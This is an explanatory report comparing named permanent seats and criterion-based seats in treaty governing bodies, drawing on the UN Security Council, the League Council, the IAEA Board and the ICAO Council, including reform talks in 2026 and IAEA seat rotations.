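# Permanent named seats and criterion-based seats in the governing bodies of treaties

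## What is a seat rule, and what are the two designs?

Treaty organisations are bodies that states set up by treaty to do a continuing job, such as inspecting nuclear plants or writing the rules for international flights. Most have two political organs: a plenary of all member states, which meets rarely, and a much smaller council or board, the governing body, which takes decisions between plenary meetings. The treaty therefore needs a seat rule, a provision that settles which states sit on the governing body and on what terms.

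Treaty drafters can choose between two basic designs for seating the most powerful members. A named seat goes to a state that the treaty identifies by name. The 1945 United Nations Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council, the organ responsible for peace and security. A criterion-based seat goes to whichever state meets a test written into the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, fills part of its board this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also uses criteria. Anyone drafting a treaty for an international agency on advanced AI would have to choose one of these designs or mix them.

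### Why a small body, and why a place on it matters

The case for a small body is mostly practical. ICAO's Assembly of all 193 member states meets only once every three years, so the ICAO Council runs the organisation in between. The Council sits in Montréal through most of the year, and each of its members keeps a permanent delegation there. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the members give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace "to ensure prompt and effective action". Size alone makes a plenary slow, since 193 governments form 18,528 pairs that might have a difference to settle, compared with 105 pairs among fifteen.

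*Equitable Representation in Councils* (Gould and Rablen, 2014) models a council as a small group of members to which the full membership delegates its decisions. Those decisions also affect the members outside the council. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member agrees to carry out the Security Council's decisions, which can include sanctions and military force. The IAEA's Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its commitments on nuclear material and, if it has, reports the state to the Security Council.

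A state with a large army or a large nuclear industry has a lot at stake in such decisions, and it often pays a large share of the costs. O'Neill and Peleg (2000) observed in *Reconciling Power and Equality* that in disputes over voting rules, rich states repeatedly demanded more power because they contributed more money. An open election could leave a state like this off the governing body, so it has reason to seek a rule that keeps it on.

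### The three texts

Article 23(1) of the UN Charter provides that the Republic of China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States "shall be permanent members of the Security Council". It gives no reason for choosing these five. It sets criteria only for the other ten members, which the General Assembly elects. The Assembly should consider a candidate's contribution to peace and security, and also geographical balance.

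Under Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute, opened for signature in 1956, the outgoing Board designates the ten "members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a technology that includes producing source materials, chiefly natural uranium and thorium. If any of eight world areas has no state among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that area. These members hold the designated seats. The General Conference, the IAEA's plenary, elects another twenty-two members, most of them by fixed regional quotas.

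ICAO's founding treaty is the Chicago Convention of 1944. ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026), a working paper for the Assembly, quotes its Article 50(b), under which the Assembly must give "adequate representation" to three kinds of state:

- states "of chief importance in air transport";
- states not otherwise included that make the largest contribution to facilities for international air navigation;
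- states not otherwise included whose presence ensures that the Council covers all the major geographic areas of the world.

The three provisions differ in how much they leave open. The Charter names its five states. The IAEA text fixes the number at ten but lets the Board choose the states. Article 50(b) fixes even less, because it only instructs voters to give "adequate" representation, which is a vague standard. Before each election, the Assembly decides how many states to elect under each heading. It allotted eight places to the states of chief importance when the Council had twenty-one members, and eleven between 2004 and 2019, when the Council had thirty-six. A large aviation power can cite the article in its campaign, but the article does not guarantee it a seat.

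### The five parts of a seat rule

Every seat rule sets out who qualifies, who decides whether they qualify, how long they stay, what power the seat carries and how members can change the rule. The three treaties set these terms as follows.

| | UN Charter: permanent members | IAEA Statute: designated seats | Chicago Convention: ICAO Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Five states listed by name | The ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced in any area without one of the ten | States of chief importance in air transport, the largest providers of navigation facilities, and states that complete the geographic spread |
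| Who decides | Nobody; the text settles it | The outgoing Board | The Assembly, by secret ballot |
| For how long | No end date | One year, with no limit on repeat terms | Three years, with no limit on repeat terms |
| With what power | One vote, and a veto outside procedural matters | One vote | No extra vote or veto for any category |
| How the rule changes | Two thirds of the General Assembly, then ratification by two thirds of members, including all five permanent members | Two thirds of votes in the General Conference, then acceptance by two thirds of members | Approval by the Assembly, then as many ratifications as the Assembly specifies |

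Under a criterion-based rule, someone has to judge which states qualify. The IAEA Statute does not define "most advanced", so in practice the outgoing Board decides what it means, and that Board includes the states whose seats are at issue. At ICAO, all the members, including those with hardly any air transport, judge which states are important in air transport. Naming the states removes most, but not all, of this problem. The UN Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, and other governments had to accept that the People's Republic of China and Russia now fill those seats.

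Length of tenure also depends on whether a member can serve consecutive terms. The IAEA's designated members serve one year at a time, half the term of the elected ones. But twenty of the elected members must leave their category when their term ends, while designated members can be chosen again immediately. The UN Charter likewise bars the Security Council's ten elected members from immediate re-election.

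Under Article 108 of the Charter, no amendment takes effect until all five permanent members have ratified it, so each can block a change to its own seat. Neither of the other two treaties requires the consent of any particular state. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to Article 50(a)* (2022) reproduces the amendment the ICAO Assembly adopted in 2016 to enlarge the Council from thirty-six seats to forty. The amendment needed 128 ratifications, which could come from any members.

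The amendment that no single state could block took almost ten years, until June 2026. The UN's enlargement of the Security Council from eleven to fifteen members, which needed the consent of all five permanent members, took less than two years, from December 1963 to August 1965. Two cases prove little about speed in general, and the UN amendment did not change the five named seats, but the lack of a veto clearly does not guarantee easy reform. The bigger advantage of a criterion is that the occupants can change without any amendment if the deciding body reaches a different answer the next time it applies the criterion.

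### Seat, vote and veto

A named seat and a veto are separate, although the best-known named seats come with a veto. The UN Charter puts them in different articles. Article 23 gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council. Article 27 gives every Council member one vote. Procedural decisions need the votes of any nine members, and all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Without that phrase, the five would still sit permanently but would have the same vote as any other member.

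The UN Charter guarantees named states seats without a veto on the Trusteeship Council, which supervised territories that the UN had placed under the administration of particular states. Article 86 assures a seat to each of the five states named in Article 23, whether or not it administers such a territory. Under Article 89 each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, so the other members could outvote any of the five.

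A named seat can also be temporary. An annex to the IAEA Statute named twelve states to a Preparatory Commission, with six more to be chosen by a conference, and the Commission ceased to exist once the first Board was in place. The Statute also names five states in a clause unrelated to seats. It could enter into force only after eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This clause gave the five a special say over whether the agency would start, but no privilege afterwards.

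A state can also hold a veto that no treaty article gives it by name. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, members' votes depend largely on the size of their economies. Amendments need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States is the only member with enough to block them alone, according to Forethought's informal research note *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The United States would lose this veto if its share of the votes fell to 15 per cent.

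A state can hold a criterion-based seat for decades. At every regular ICAO election from 1977 to 2019, the "chief importance" category had as many candidates as places. The same ten states stood every time, with Russia following the Soviet Union, and China joined them in 2004. The ten could very reliably expect to win, but they had no right to the seats. In 2022 the vote left one of the seats empty, and *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) does not include Russia in its list of the forty Council members for November 2026.

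States can create the same expectation without a written rule. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, describes the board of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development conference. All its members were elected, but a gentleman's agreement ensured that the largest states were always among them.

### Why states accept unequal representation

The UN Charter and the IAEA Statute both declare all members equal as sovereign states, yet both give some members seats on better terms than others. *Reforming the IMF's Weighted Voting System* (Rapkin and Strand, 2024) traces the long dispute between rich and poor countries over IMF votes to the same conflict between equal status and unequal treatment.

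Zamora argues that governments came to accept unequal voting because they gradually realised that international organisations would not function without it. The evidence of these treaties makes this more believable than the principled argument he also considers, which is that if people are equal, a state with many people should count for more than a state with few. That argument cannot explain why the richer or stronger of two states with similar populations should have more votes.

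Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, see a conflict between making collective decisions efficiently and protecting each member's legitimate interests. In passages that Forethought quotes, they distinguish decision costs, the time and bargaining it takes to reach a decision, from exploitation costs, what members stand to lose when others outvote them. In a body of *n* members where a proposal needs *k* votes, decision costs rise as *k* goes from a bare majority towards *n*, because more states have to agree. Exploitation costs fall, because a winning coalition leaves fewer states on the losing side. A sensible voting rule keeps the sum of the two costs low.

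The same reasoning applies to seats. Shrinking the body makes decisions easier to reach, but it exposes every state without a seat to decisions it can't vote on. Posner and Sykes add that states differ in how much they lose from an adverse decision. If one state could lose a great deal, guaranteeing it a seat removes much of the danger and adds only one participant. Giving it a veto removes nearly all of the danger but leads to many more blocked decisions.

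Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), as Forethought summarises them, treat control over decisions as one of five features that states choose when they design an institution, along with membership, scope, centralisation and flexibility. They explain those choices by the number of states involved, uncertainty, and the difficulty of sharing gains and enforcing rules. A seat rule is a choice about control, and how easily it can be changed is a choice about flexibility, so deciding either one partly settles the other.

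The weaker members agree largely because the organisation can hardly manage without certain states, which can manage without it. A model described by the Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE) gives a veto to states whose cooperation needs encouragement, extra voting weight to states that might not respect the agreement, and nothing extra to states that will comply whatever happens. This puts reliable members at a disadvantage, but it is a reasonably accurate description of the bargaining.

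Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is an example. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control in return for the good publicity of a shared one. Under the interim agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which meant some European support. After sixty days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could meet without European votes.

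According to Zamora, African governments kept rich countries out of the African Development Bank to escape their influence, and as a result the bank had trouble raising private capital. In 1973 it set up a separate fund in which the rich countries held half the votes.

These arguments support an assured place for certain states at founding. They do not settle whether the treaty should name those states or describe them, and they give no reason to think that the same states will be indispensable fifty years later. One formal result weighs against permanent seats. In Caro-Burnett's *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, the best rule over a wide range of assumptions gives votes to only some countries, much like a council, but which countries hold the votes depends on what the members currently want. The closest real parallel is the Security Council's ten rotating seats.

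Weaker states also get something in return. At the UN, a Security Council decision needs nine votes, so the five permanent members need the support of at least four of the ten elected ones, and any seven members can block a decision by withholding their votes. Elsewhere, weaker states often have a right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, found exit clauses in 41 per cent of organisations that decide unanimously, 57 per cent of those that decide by majority with equal votes, and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. This pattern fits the idea that exit insures the weak against the strong, as does their regression on organisations created between 1945 and 2014. A correlation cannot show that the clauses persuaded any state, but an adviser to the US State Department made the same argument when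 governments were founding the IMF. He argued that large countries would use their votes with more restraint because they knew small ones could withdraw. The IAEA Statute lets a member leave whenever it is unwilling to accept an amendment, while the UN Charter has no exit clause.

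## How did five states come to be named in the UN Charter, and what has naming them done?

The idea of reserving seats for the strongest states is older than the UN. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, began work in 1920 with a Council of permanent and elected members. The governments that drafted the Charter in 1944 and 1945 had watched that Council collapse.

### The League of Nations Council

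Article 4 of the League's Covenant, in the text that UN Geneva publishes, gave seats on the Council to the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers" and to four other members selected by the Assembly. The phrase referred to a fixed list of states, although it reads like a criterion, because the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant, defined those powers as the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. The US Senate never approved the treaty, so the Council started with four permanent members instead of five.

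Unlike the UN Charter, the Covenant also allowed new permanent members to be added without an amendment. The Council could name them if a majority of the Assembly approved. But the Council had to decide unanimously, so any sitting member, permanent or elected, could block an addition.

Germany's admission to the League led to a dispute over permanent seats on the Council. The Allies had kept Germany out in 1919. According to the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the German delegation sent them its own scheme for a league, in 66 articles, and they answered that theirs was much more practical. By 1926 the Allies wanted Germany in, and Germany insisted on a permanent seat. Brazil, Spain and Poland then asked for permanent seats too. Brazil, then an elected member of the Council, blocked Germany's seat in March and announced in June that it was leaving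 the League.

Germany got its seat in September. To console the others, the League raised the number of elected seats from six to nine and let a few elected members stand for immediate re-election. Poland settled for this. Spain gave notice of withdrawal but changed its mind in 1928, before the two-year notice period ran out, while Brazil left and never rejoined.

Permanent seats did little to keep states in the League. Japan and Germany gave notice of withdrawal in 1933, and Italy in 1937. The Soviet Union received a permanent seat when it joined in 1934. The League expelled it in December 1939 for invading Finland, leaving only Britain and France with permanent seats.

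### Why these five

In October 1943 the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China declared in Moscow that they would set up a new organisation to keep the peace. Their delegates drew up its outline at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, between August and October 1944. The outline gave permanent seats to those four states and, "in due course", to France. France's seat was deferred because the Allies did not recognise Charles de Gaulle's provisional government until about two weeks after the talks ended.

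The choice of the five states depended more on alliances than on any comparison of strength. US President Franklin Roosevelt insisted on China, although neither Winston Churchill nor Joseph Stalin regarded it as a great power. Churchill wanted France restored as a counterweight in Europe. Roosevelt also suggested Brazil as a sixth permanent member, but he dropped the idea after the British and Soviet delegates objected and several of his advisers disliked it. Article 106 of the United Nations Charter still reflects the wartime origin of the list. It makes the parties to the Moscow declaration "and France" jointly responsible for keeping the peace until the Security Council has forces available.

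The drafters worried most that one of the strongest states would stay out, as the United States had stayed out of the League of Nations. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull told senators in 1944 that the veto was in the plan mainly because of the United States. The Soviet Union, which expected the other members to outvote it regularly, insisted on the veto at least as firmly. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945.

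Fifty states met in San Francisco that April to finish the Charter. Most of the smaller ones accepted the five permanent seats and objected instead to the veto. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led an attempt to remove the veto from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes. It failed by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions. The great powers had made it clear that there would be no Charter without the veto. The committee then approved the Yalta formula by thirty votes to two, again with fifteen abstentions.

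The smaller states won some concessions. Canada and other middle-sized countries that had contributed heavily to the war wanted such contributions to count, so Article 23 includes contribution as a criterion for electing members. Several governments also wanted a chance to revisit the arrangement, and Article 109 put a review conference on the agenda of the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955. The Assembly agreed in principle to hold one "at an appropriate time" but has never called it.

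### How the Charter locks the names in

Removing one of the five would require an amendment, which that state would have to ratify under Article 108. Amendments proposed by a review conference need the same five ratifications under Article 109. Under Article 6, the General Assembly can expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, and a permanent member can veto the recommendation. The League, by contrast, expelled a permanent member without that member's consent.

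The veto has proved more flexible than the list of names. Article 27(3) requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, so read literally, it would let an abstention block a decision. The Council has long allowed decisions to pass despite abstentions, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

The same paragraph requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The Council has largely let this duty lapse. UN Transcripts' *Reform of the Security Council* (2026), an automatically generated record of a June 2026 negotiating session, records Poland and Kenya calling for members to apply it fully. Full application would restrain the veto a little without any amendment.

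### The enlargement of 1965

The Charter originally provided for eleven Council members, six of them elected. By the end of 1963 decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership, and the new African and Asian states wanted more seats. For years the Soviet Union had refused any amendment as long as the government on Taiwan held China's seat.

In December 1963 the Assembly adopted an amendment adding four elected seats to the Council, by 97 votes to 11 with 4 abstentions. Of the five permanent members, only the Republic of China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by the end of August 1965. The usual explanation is that none of them wanted to be the state that kept the newly independent countries out while the superpowers were competing for their friendship. A permanent member's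 vote in the Assembly therefore does not reliably predict whether it will ratify. The amendment, which took effect in 1965, left the five permanent seats unchanged and is the only enlargement the Council has had.

India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, argued in October 2026 that the enlargement strengthened the five permanent members by moving the ratio of permanent to elected members from 5:6 to 5:10, according to the Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”* (2026).

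The numbers don't bear out the second half of that claim. Before 1965 a decision needed seven votes, so the five had to find only two elected supporters, against four today. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, imagines the members joining a coalition in random order and credits whichever member's vote turns it into a winning one. An elected member earns the credit only if all five permanent members and exactly one fewer elected member than necessary have joined before it. Its share of power was therefore

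- C(5,1) × 6! × 4! / 11! ≈ 0.22 per cent in the Council of eleven;
- C(9,3) × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.19 per cent in the Council of fifteen.

Multiplying by the number of elected seats gives the elected members a combined 1.3 per cent before the enlargement and 1.9 per cent after it, with the rest held by the five permanent members. The index does not measure persuasion, reputation or the work that elected members do in drafting resolutions, so it understates their influence. But it does support India's more modest claim in June 2026 that adding only elected seats would leave the decision-making structure fundamentally unchanged, as reported in IANS's *India rejects proposal to expand only non-permanent UNSC membership* (2026).

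### The test for elected members

Article 23 says that a candidate's contribution should count "in the first instance" when elected members are chosen, with geography second. In practice geography comes first, and no UN organ scores candidates' contributions. When the Assembly enlarged the Council, it divided the elected seats among regions. The regional groups now settle many elections in advance by nominating only as many candidates as they have seats, and African states largely take turns.

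Nobody has to apply the test, but it has some influence as one argument among several in contested elections, where governments advertise their peacekeeping troops and aid budgets. Japan, for decades one of the largest contributors to the UN budget, has served twelve terms, and Brazil eleven. But Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, with about 110,000 people, served in 2020 and 2021, while more than fifty members have never served.

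### When a named state changes

In 1949 the Chinese Communists won the civil war and founded the People's Republic of China. The government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan but kept China's seat and veto for another twenty-two years. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council in protest from January to August 1950, and in its absence the Council authorised the use of force in Korea. In 1955 the government on Taiwan vetoed Mongolia's admission to the UN.

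From 1961 the United States persuaded the Assembly to treat any change in China's representation as an important question, which requires a two-thirds majority. In October 1971 a motion to keep this requirement failed by 59 votes to 55. The Assembly then adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. This was slightly more than two thirds of those voting, so the resolution would have met the requirement anyway. It recognised the representatives of the People's Republic as "the only legitimate representatives of China" and expelled those of the government on Taiwan.

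Nobody amended the Charter, and no permanent member could veto the resolution. The Assembly treated China as a continuing member and decided only which government represented it. This was sensible, but it meant that the Assembly chose who held a seat that the Charter was supposed to have already assigned.

The Soviet seat changed hands with even less formality. In December 1991 the leaders of eleven former Soviet republics declared that they supported Russia taking over the Soviet Union's UN membership, including its permanent seat. On 24 December President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Russia was continuing that membership. The Secretary-General circulated the letter, no state objected, and Russia took the seat without a vote.

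Serbia and Montenegro claimed to continue Yugoslavia's UN membership, but in September 1992 the General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation, told them to apply as a new member. Russia's claim to continue the Soviet Union's membership had succeeded because other states accepted it, whereas they did not accept this one. Since 2022 Ukraine has argued that Russia never lawfully acquired the Soviet seat, but no UN organ has acted on the argument. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council in a 2022 vote, but its Security Council seat is not subject to election.

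Correcting the two outdated names in Article 23 would require an amendment, and governments have preferred to leave them in place.

### What the reformers want

Nearly every government says it wants to reform the Council. The rival proposals differ most over whether more states should hold permanent seats, and who would choose those states.

| Proposal | New seats | Who would choose the holders | Veto for the new seats |
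|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | Six permanent, four or five elected | The General Assembly, in a single election, followed by an amendment | In the group's 2005 draft, unused until a review after fifteen years; India now insists on equal rights |
| African common position | Two permanent and two elected seats for Africa | The African Union | Yes, for as long as the veto exists |
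| Uniting for Consensus | Elected seats only, some with longer terms | The General Assembly, at regular elections | No |
| Fixed regional seats, from the co-chairs of the negotiations | Six or seven, each tied to a region | The General Assembly, for long terms with up to two re-elections | Yes |

The Group of Four wants permanent seats for its own members, but the plan it put forward in 2005 would fill the new seats by election. States would stand as candidates, the Assembly would choose the new permanent members by a two-thirds majority, and an amendment would then add the winners to Article 23. The election would happen only once, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs criticises this, describing it as one election that gives permanent terms.

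Uniting for Consensus is a group of twelve states that opposes any new permanent seats. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026) lists Italy, Spain, Malta and San Marino from Europe; Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Colombia and Argentina from the Americas; and Türkiye, Pakistan and South Korea. The group argues that only regular elections keep members accountable and respect the equality of states. It wants to abolish the veto and, until then, limit its use in cases such as mass atrocities. Several members are also regional rivals of a state in the Group of Four: Pakistan of India, Italy of Germany, South Korea of Japan, and Argentina and Mexico of Brazil. These rivalries illustrate a drawback of permanent seats, each of which raises one state above its neighbours for good, but they don't make the group's argument wrong.

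African governments say permanent seats for the continent would repair a historical injustice, since most of Africa was under colonial rule in 1945. In their common position, they oppose the veto in principle but want new permanent members to have it if the old ones keep it. The position does not name the countries that would take the seats. At the June 2026 session, Kenya spoke of Africa's right to determine its own representatives. Pakistan, which opposes permanent seats for individual states, asked the co-chairs to distinguish Africa's demand as a continent from claims that countries make for themselves. The African Union would still have to pick two states out of more than fifty, and Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt have all shown interest.

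The fixed regional seats are an attempt at compromise. AlBanai (2026), one of the negotiation's two co-chairs, describes the idea in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation*. The seats would belong to regions, and the states holding them would face re-election. While in office, those states would have the same powers as the present five permanent members, including the veto. The Council would have at most about 22 members, and under a review clause states could adjust the scheme later.

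Few governments have liked it. In another session recorded in UN Transcripts, the Group of Four said the proposed seats were essentially the same as the existing elected ones, because their holders could not be sure of keeping them. India likened the scheme to giving the ten elected members a veto, and Pakistan, which is in the opposing camp, said extending the veto was neither desirable nor feasible. Spain and Poland were willing to discuss it.

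Adding veto holders can cause more proposals to be blocked, and the Group of Four's plan would also have this problem if its new members gained the veto. If each veto holder independently blocked one proposal in twenty, five would let through 77 per cent of proposals (0.95⁵) and eleven would let through 57 per cent (0.95¹¹). Real vetoes are not independent, since allies often object to the same things, so the actual loss might be smaller. But Poland's envoy had a point when he compared enlarging the Council without dealing with the veto to adding carriages to a train that can hardly leave the station.

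The five themselves disagree:

- France supports permanent seats for all four members of the Group of Four and two for Africa, in a Council of 25. It also promotes, with Mexico, a voluntary promise not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, which 118 states have joined.
- Britain has likewise backed the Group of Four and permanent African representation.
- The United States proposed two permanent seats for Africa in September 2024, as Firstpost's *US proposes two permanent UN Security Council seats for Africa* (2024) reported, but without the veto.
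- Russia, according to Sevriuk and Kostina (2026), in *Масса вето*, supports new members from Asia and Africa and opposes any more from the West, which rules out Germany and Japan.
- China sees agreement only on adding elected seats. In October 2026, as Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026) reports, it called regional rotating seats fairer than enlarging the two existing categories.

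The five permanent members risk very little by taking these positions while there is no amendment to ratify, because each can support a candidate that it expects another permanent member to block.

### Where the negotiations stand in late 2026

The intergovernmental negotiations, the Assembly's forum for Council reform, began in 2009 and still have no negotiating text. In 2024 UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, which asked the co-chairs to develop a consolidated model, a single outline combining the rival proposals. The United Nations' *Revised Co Chairs Elements Paper 2025* (2025) called this "a clear objective". The next session brought the long-awaited African model but no consolidated one, and on 28 July 2026 the Assembly carried the talks over to its eighty-first session. Prokerala's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) quotes India's complaint that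 seventeen cycles had passed with "no liberation in sight".

The dispute over procedure is also a dispute over substance. The Group of Four, the Nordic countries and a group of developing states called the L69 want a negotiating text soon, with disagreements written in as alternatives, because they think states will bargain only over a written text. Uniting for Consensus, the Arab Group, the African Group and China want agreement on the main principles first. A text would show how many states support each option, which would favour the side with the most support.

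At the June session, the Group of Four counted more than 110 states in favour of adding both permanent and non-permanent seats, which is more than the 97 needed for a simple majority of the UN's 193 members. Uniting for Consensus answers that many states have not spoken, that some belong to several groups, and that the supporters have different kinds of permanent seat in mind. Even if the count is right, it falls short of the 129 votes that an amendment needs in the General Assembly. Yokota (2026), in *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, adds that political support, negotiation of a text, adoption and ratification are separate steps, and that majority political support does not remove the five permanent members' power to block ratification.

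In September 2026 the Group of Four's foreign ministers called the talks "largely ineffective" and said they were willing to pursue reform in other forums, according to Prokerala's *G4 ministers express 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process* (2026). China opposes using other forums and insists that the negotiations are "the only legitimate platform", as Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026) reported in July. *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform* (Louis, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the outgoing president of the Assembly, considered the new models a step forward but conceded that agreement among the five was "not really realistic".

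Sevriuk and Kostina's late-September article reported hopes of first agreements by the end of the year. A month later, RIA Novosti's *Согласованной модели реформы Совбеза ООН пока нет, заявили в ООН* (2026) quoted Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, as saying that no concept had the support of an overwhelming majority. The public positions of that autumn make an amendment within the next few years look very unlikely.

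### Was naming them worth it?

The best argument for naming states is that it makes their membership certain. For eight decades no committee has had to decide whether Britain is still powerful enough for its seat, and the Council has never had to stop work while its strongest members stood for election. The one long dispute was over which government should occupy China's seat.

The other argument for naming states is that it keeps them in the organisation. None of the five has left the UN, whereas three of the League's permanent members left and a fourth never joined. But the states that left the League had permanent seats too, so a guaranteed seat cannot be the whole explanation. The UN also gave its permanent members, and only them, a veto, which makes it very hard for the organisation to act against them. Nuclear weapons and the outcome of the war also made the two periods different. The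 record therefore supports protecting the strongest states from hostile decisions more clearly than it supports naming them in a treaty.

Critics say the Charter fixed a ranking of powers that was already doubtful in 1945, when France had recently emerged from occupation and China was about to resume its civil war. Germany and Japan, whose wartime enemies wrote the Charter, have had larger economies than Britain or France for decades, and India is the most populous country. NDTV's *We Must All Be Bold Enough To Change, World Won't Wait* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in early 2026 that structures which do not reflect the present world "will lose legitimacy". That September, the Group of Four's ministers blamed the Council's failure to keep the peace on its "anachronistic" architecture, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *G4 countries call for immediate UNSC reform*.

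The Council's loss of legitimacy is hard to measure. Most critics who say it has lost legitimacy want a seat or a smaller role for the five permanent members. Governments still campaign for years to win a two-year elected term, which they probably would not do if the Council were discredited. Much of the public anger is about vetoes over particular wars, and a Council with better-chosen veto holders could deadlock just as often.

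The complaint about the frozen ranking is stronger, but the ranking is frozen mainly because of Article 108, which governs Charter amendments. The League also started from a fixed list, but its Council and Assembly added Germany in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934 without amending the treaty. If the Charter had kept that route and let an ordinary Council majority use it, India or Japan might well have joined the list long ago, though there would still have been no way to remove Britain or France.

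## How does the IAEA pick the states "most advanced" in atomic technology?

Eleven years after the San Francisco conference, many of the same governments negotiated the Statute of the IAEA. Its main seat rule has the Board of Governors decide every year which members are "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", rather than naming the strongest states. The Board's choices hardly change from year to year, and some delegates were calling these "permanent seats" before the agency existed.

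### The yearly designation

The Board chooses these states at its June meeting, because Article VI.B of the Statute sets a deadline of sixty days before the General Conference, which normally meets in September. All 35 sitting members take part, including the elected ones. The states they designate take office when the conference closes and serve until the end of the next one.

The Statute doesn't fix the number of designated seats, because the Board adds a member for every area that has none among the ten most advanced in the world. The total could range from ten, if those ten states covered all eight areas, to seventeen, if they all came from one. In practice, three areas have no state among the ten, so there are thirteen designated seats and twenty-two elected ones.

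The rule on designation in the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* doesn't define "most advanced" either. It only repeats the deadline and refers back to the Statute. Later attempts to quantify the phrase never produced a binding formula. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the agency's archives, adds that the official memorandum separated the world leaders from the states designated for their areas only for the first Board. Since then the Board has listed them together.

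Designation needs only a simple majority, and the Board usually approves the list without a vote. Objections to a member's conduct rarely matter. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), delivered at the June meeting, called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate the territorial integrity of another IAEA member. Ukraine and Britain supported the statement. But the EU also acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI.A.1, which is about technology, and Russia kept its seat. The one clear exception was in 1977, when the Board passed over South Africa.

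### Who holds the thirteen seats

Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists the Board for 2025–26. Subtracting the eleven members that the IAEA (2025) reported as newly elected and the eleven elected a year earlier leaves thirteen designated members.

| Area | Designated members, 2025–26 | Elected seats reserved for the area |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
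| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |

Two more elected seats are not tied to a single area. It is easy to work out which states are the ten world leaders and which are the three area leaders. The ten come from North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Far East, and the Middle East and South Asia, while Brazil, South Africa and Australia represent the three areas that have no state among the ten.

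Eleven of the thirteen seats have settled holders. The Latin American seat and the fourth Western European one rotate by informal agreement.

Argentina and Brazil have alternated between a designated seat and an elected one since the agency began. Brazil had the designated seat on the first Board, in 1957, and Argentina an elected one. They had swapped by 1963 and swapped back by 1973. Wikipedia's *Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists Argentina as designated and Brazil as elected in 2019–20. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* records Argentina winning an elected seat in 2020 and Brazil in 2022. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) reports that Brazil won another elected seat in September 2026, so by the same pattern the designated seat should now have passed to Argentina.

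The swap keeps both countries on the Board at all times. The bar on immediate re-election covers only a return "in the same category", so Brazil can spend two years in a designated seat and then stand for election again. As a result, the other Latin American countries in effect share four elected seats instead of five.

In Western Europe, the fourth designated seat went to Belgium in 2019–20, Finland in 2023–24 and the Netherlands in 2025–26. Finland and the Netherlands had just completed two-year elected terms, so designation gave them a third year on the Board. France, Germany and Britain don't take part in this rotation.

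These arrangements are hard to reconcile with the Statute's wording. If Brazil is the most advanced country in Latin America one year, Argentina can't easily be the most advanced the next. The Board evidently accepts what the countries of an area have agreed among themselves. But the vague wording has also helped to prevent disputes. Argentina belongs to the group that opposes a permanent UN Security Council seat for Brazil, yet the two rivals have shared a seat for almost seventy years at the IAEA, where no text requires a permanent choice between them.

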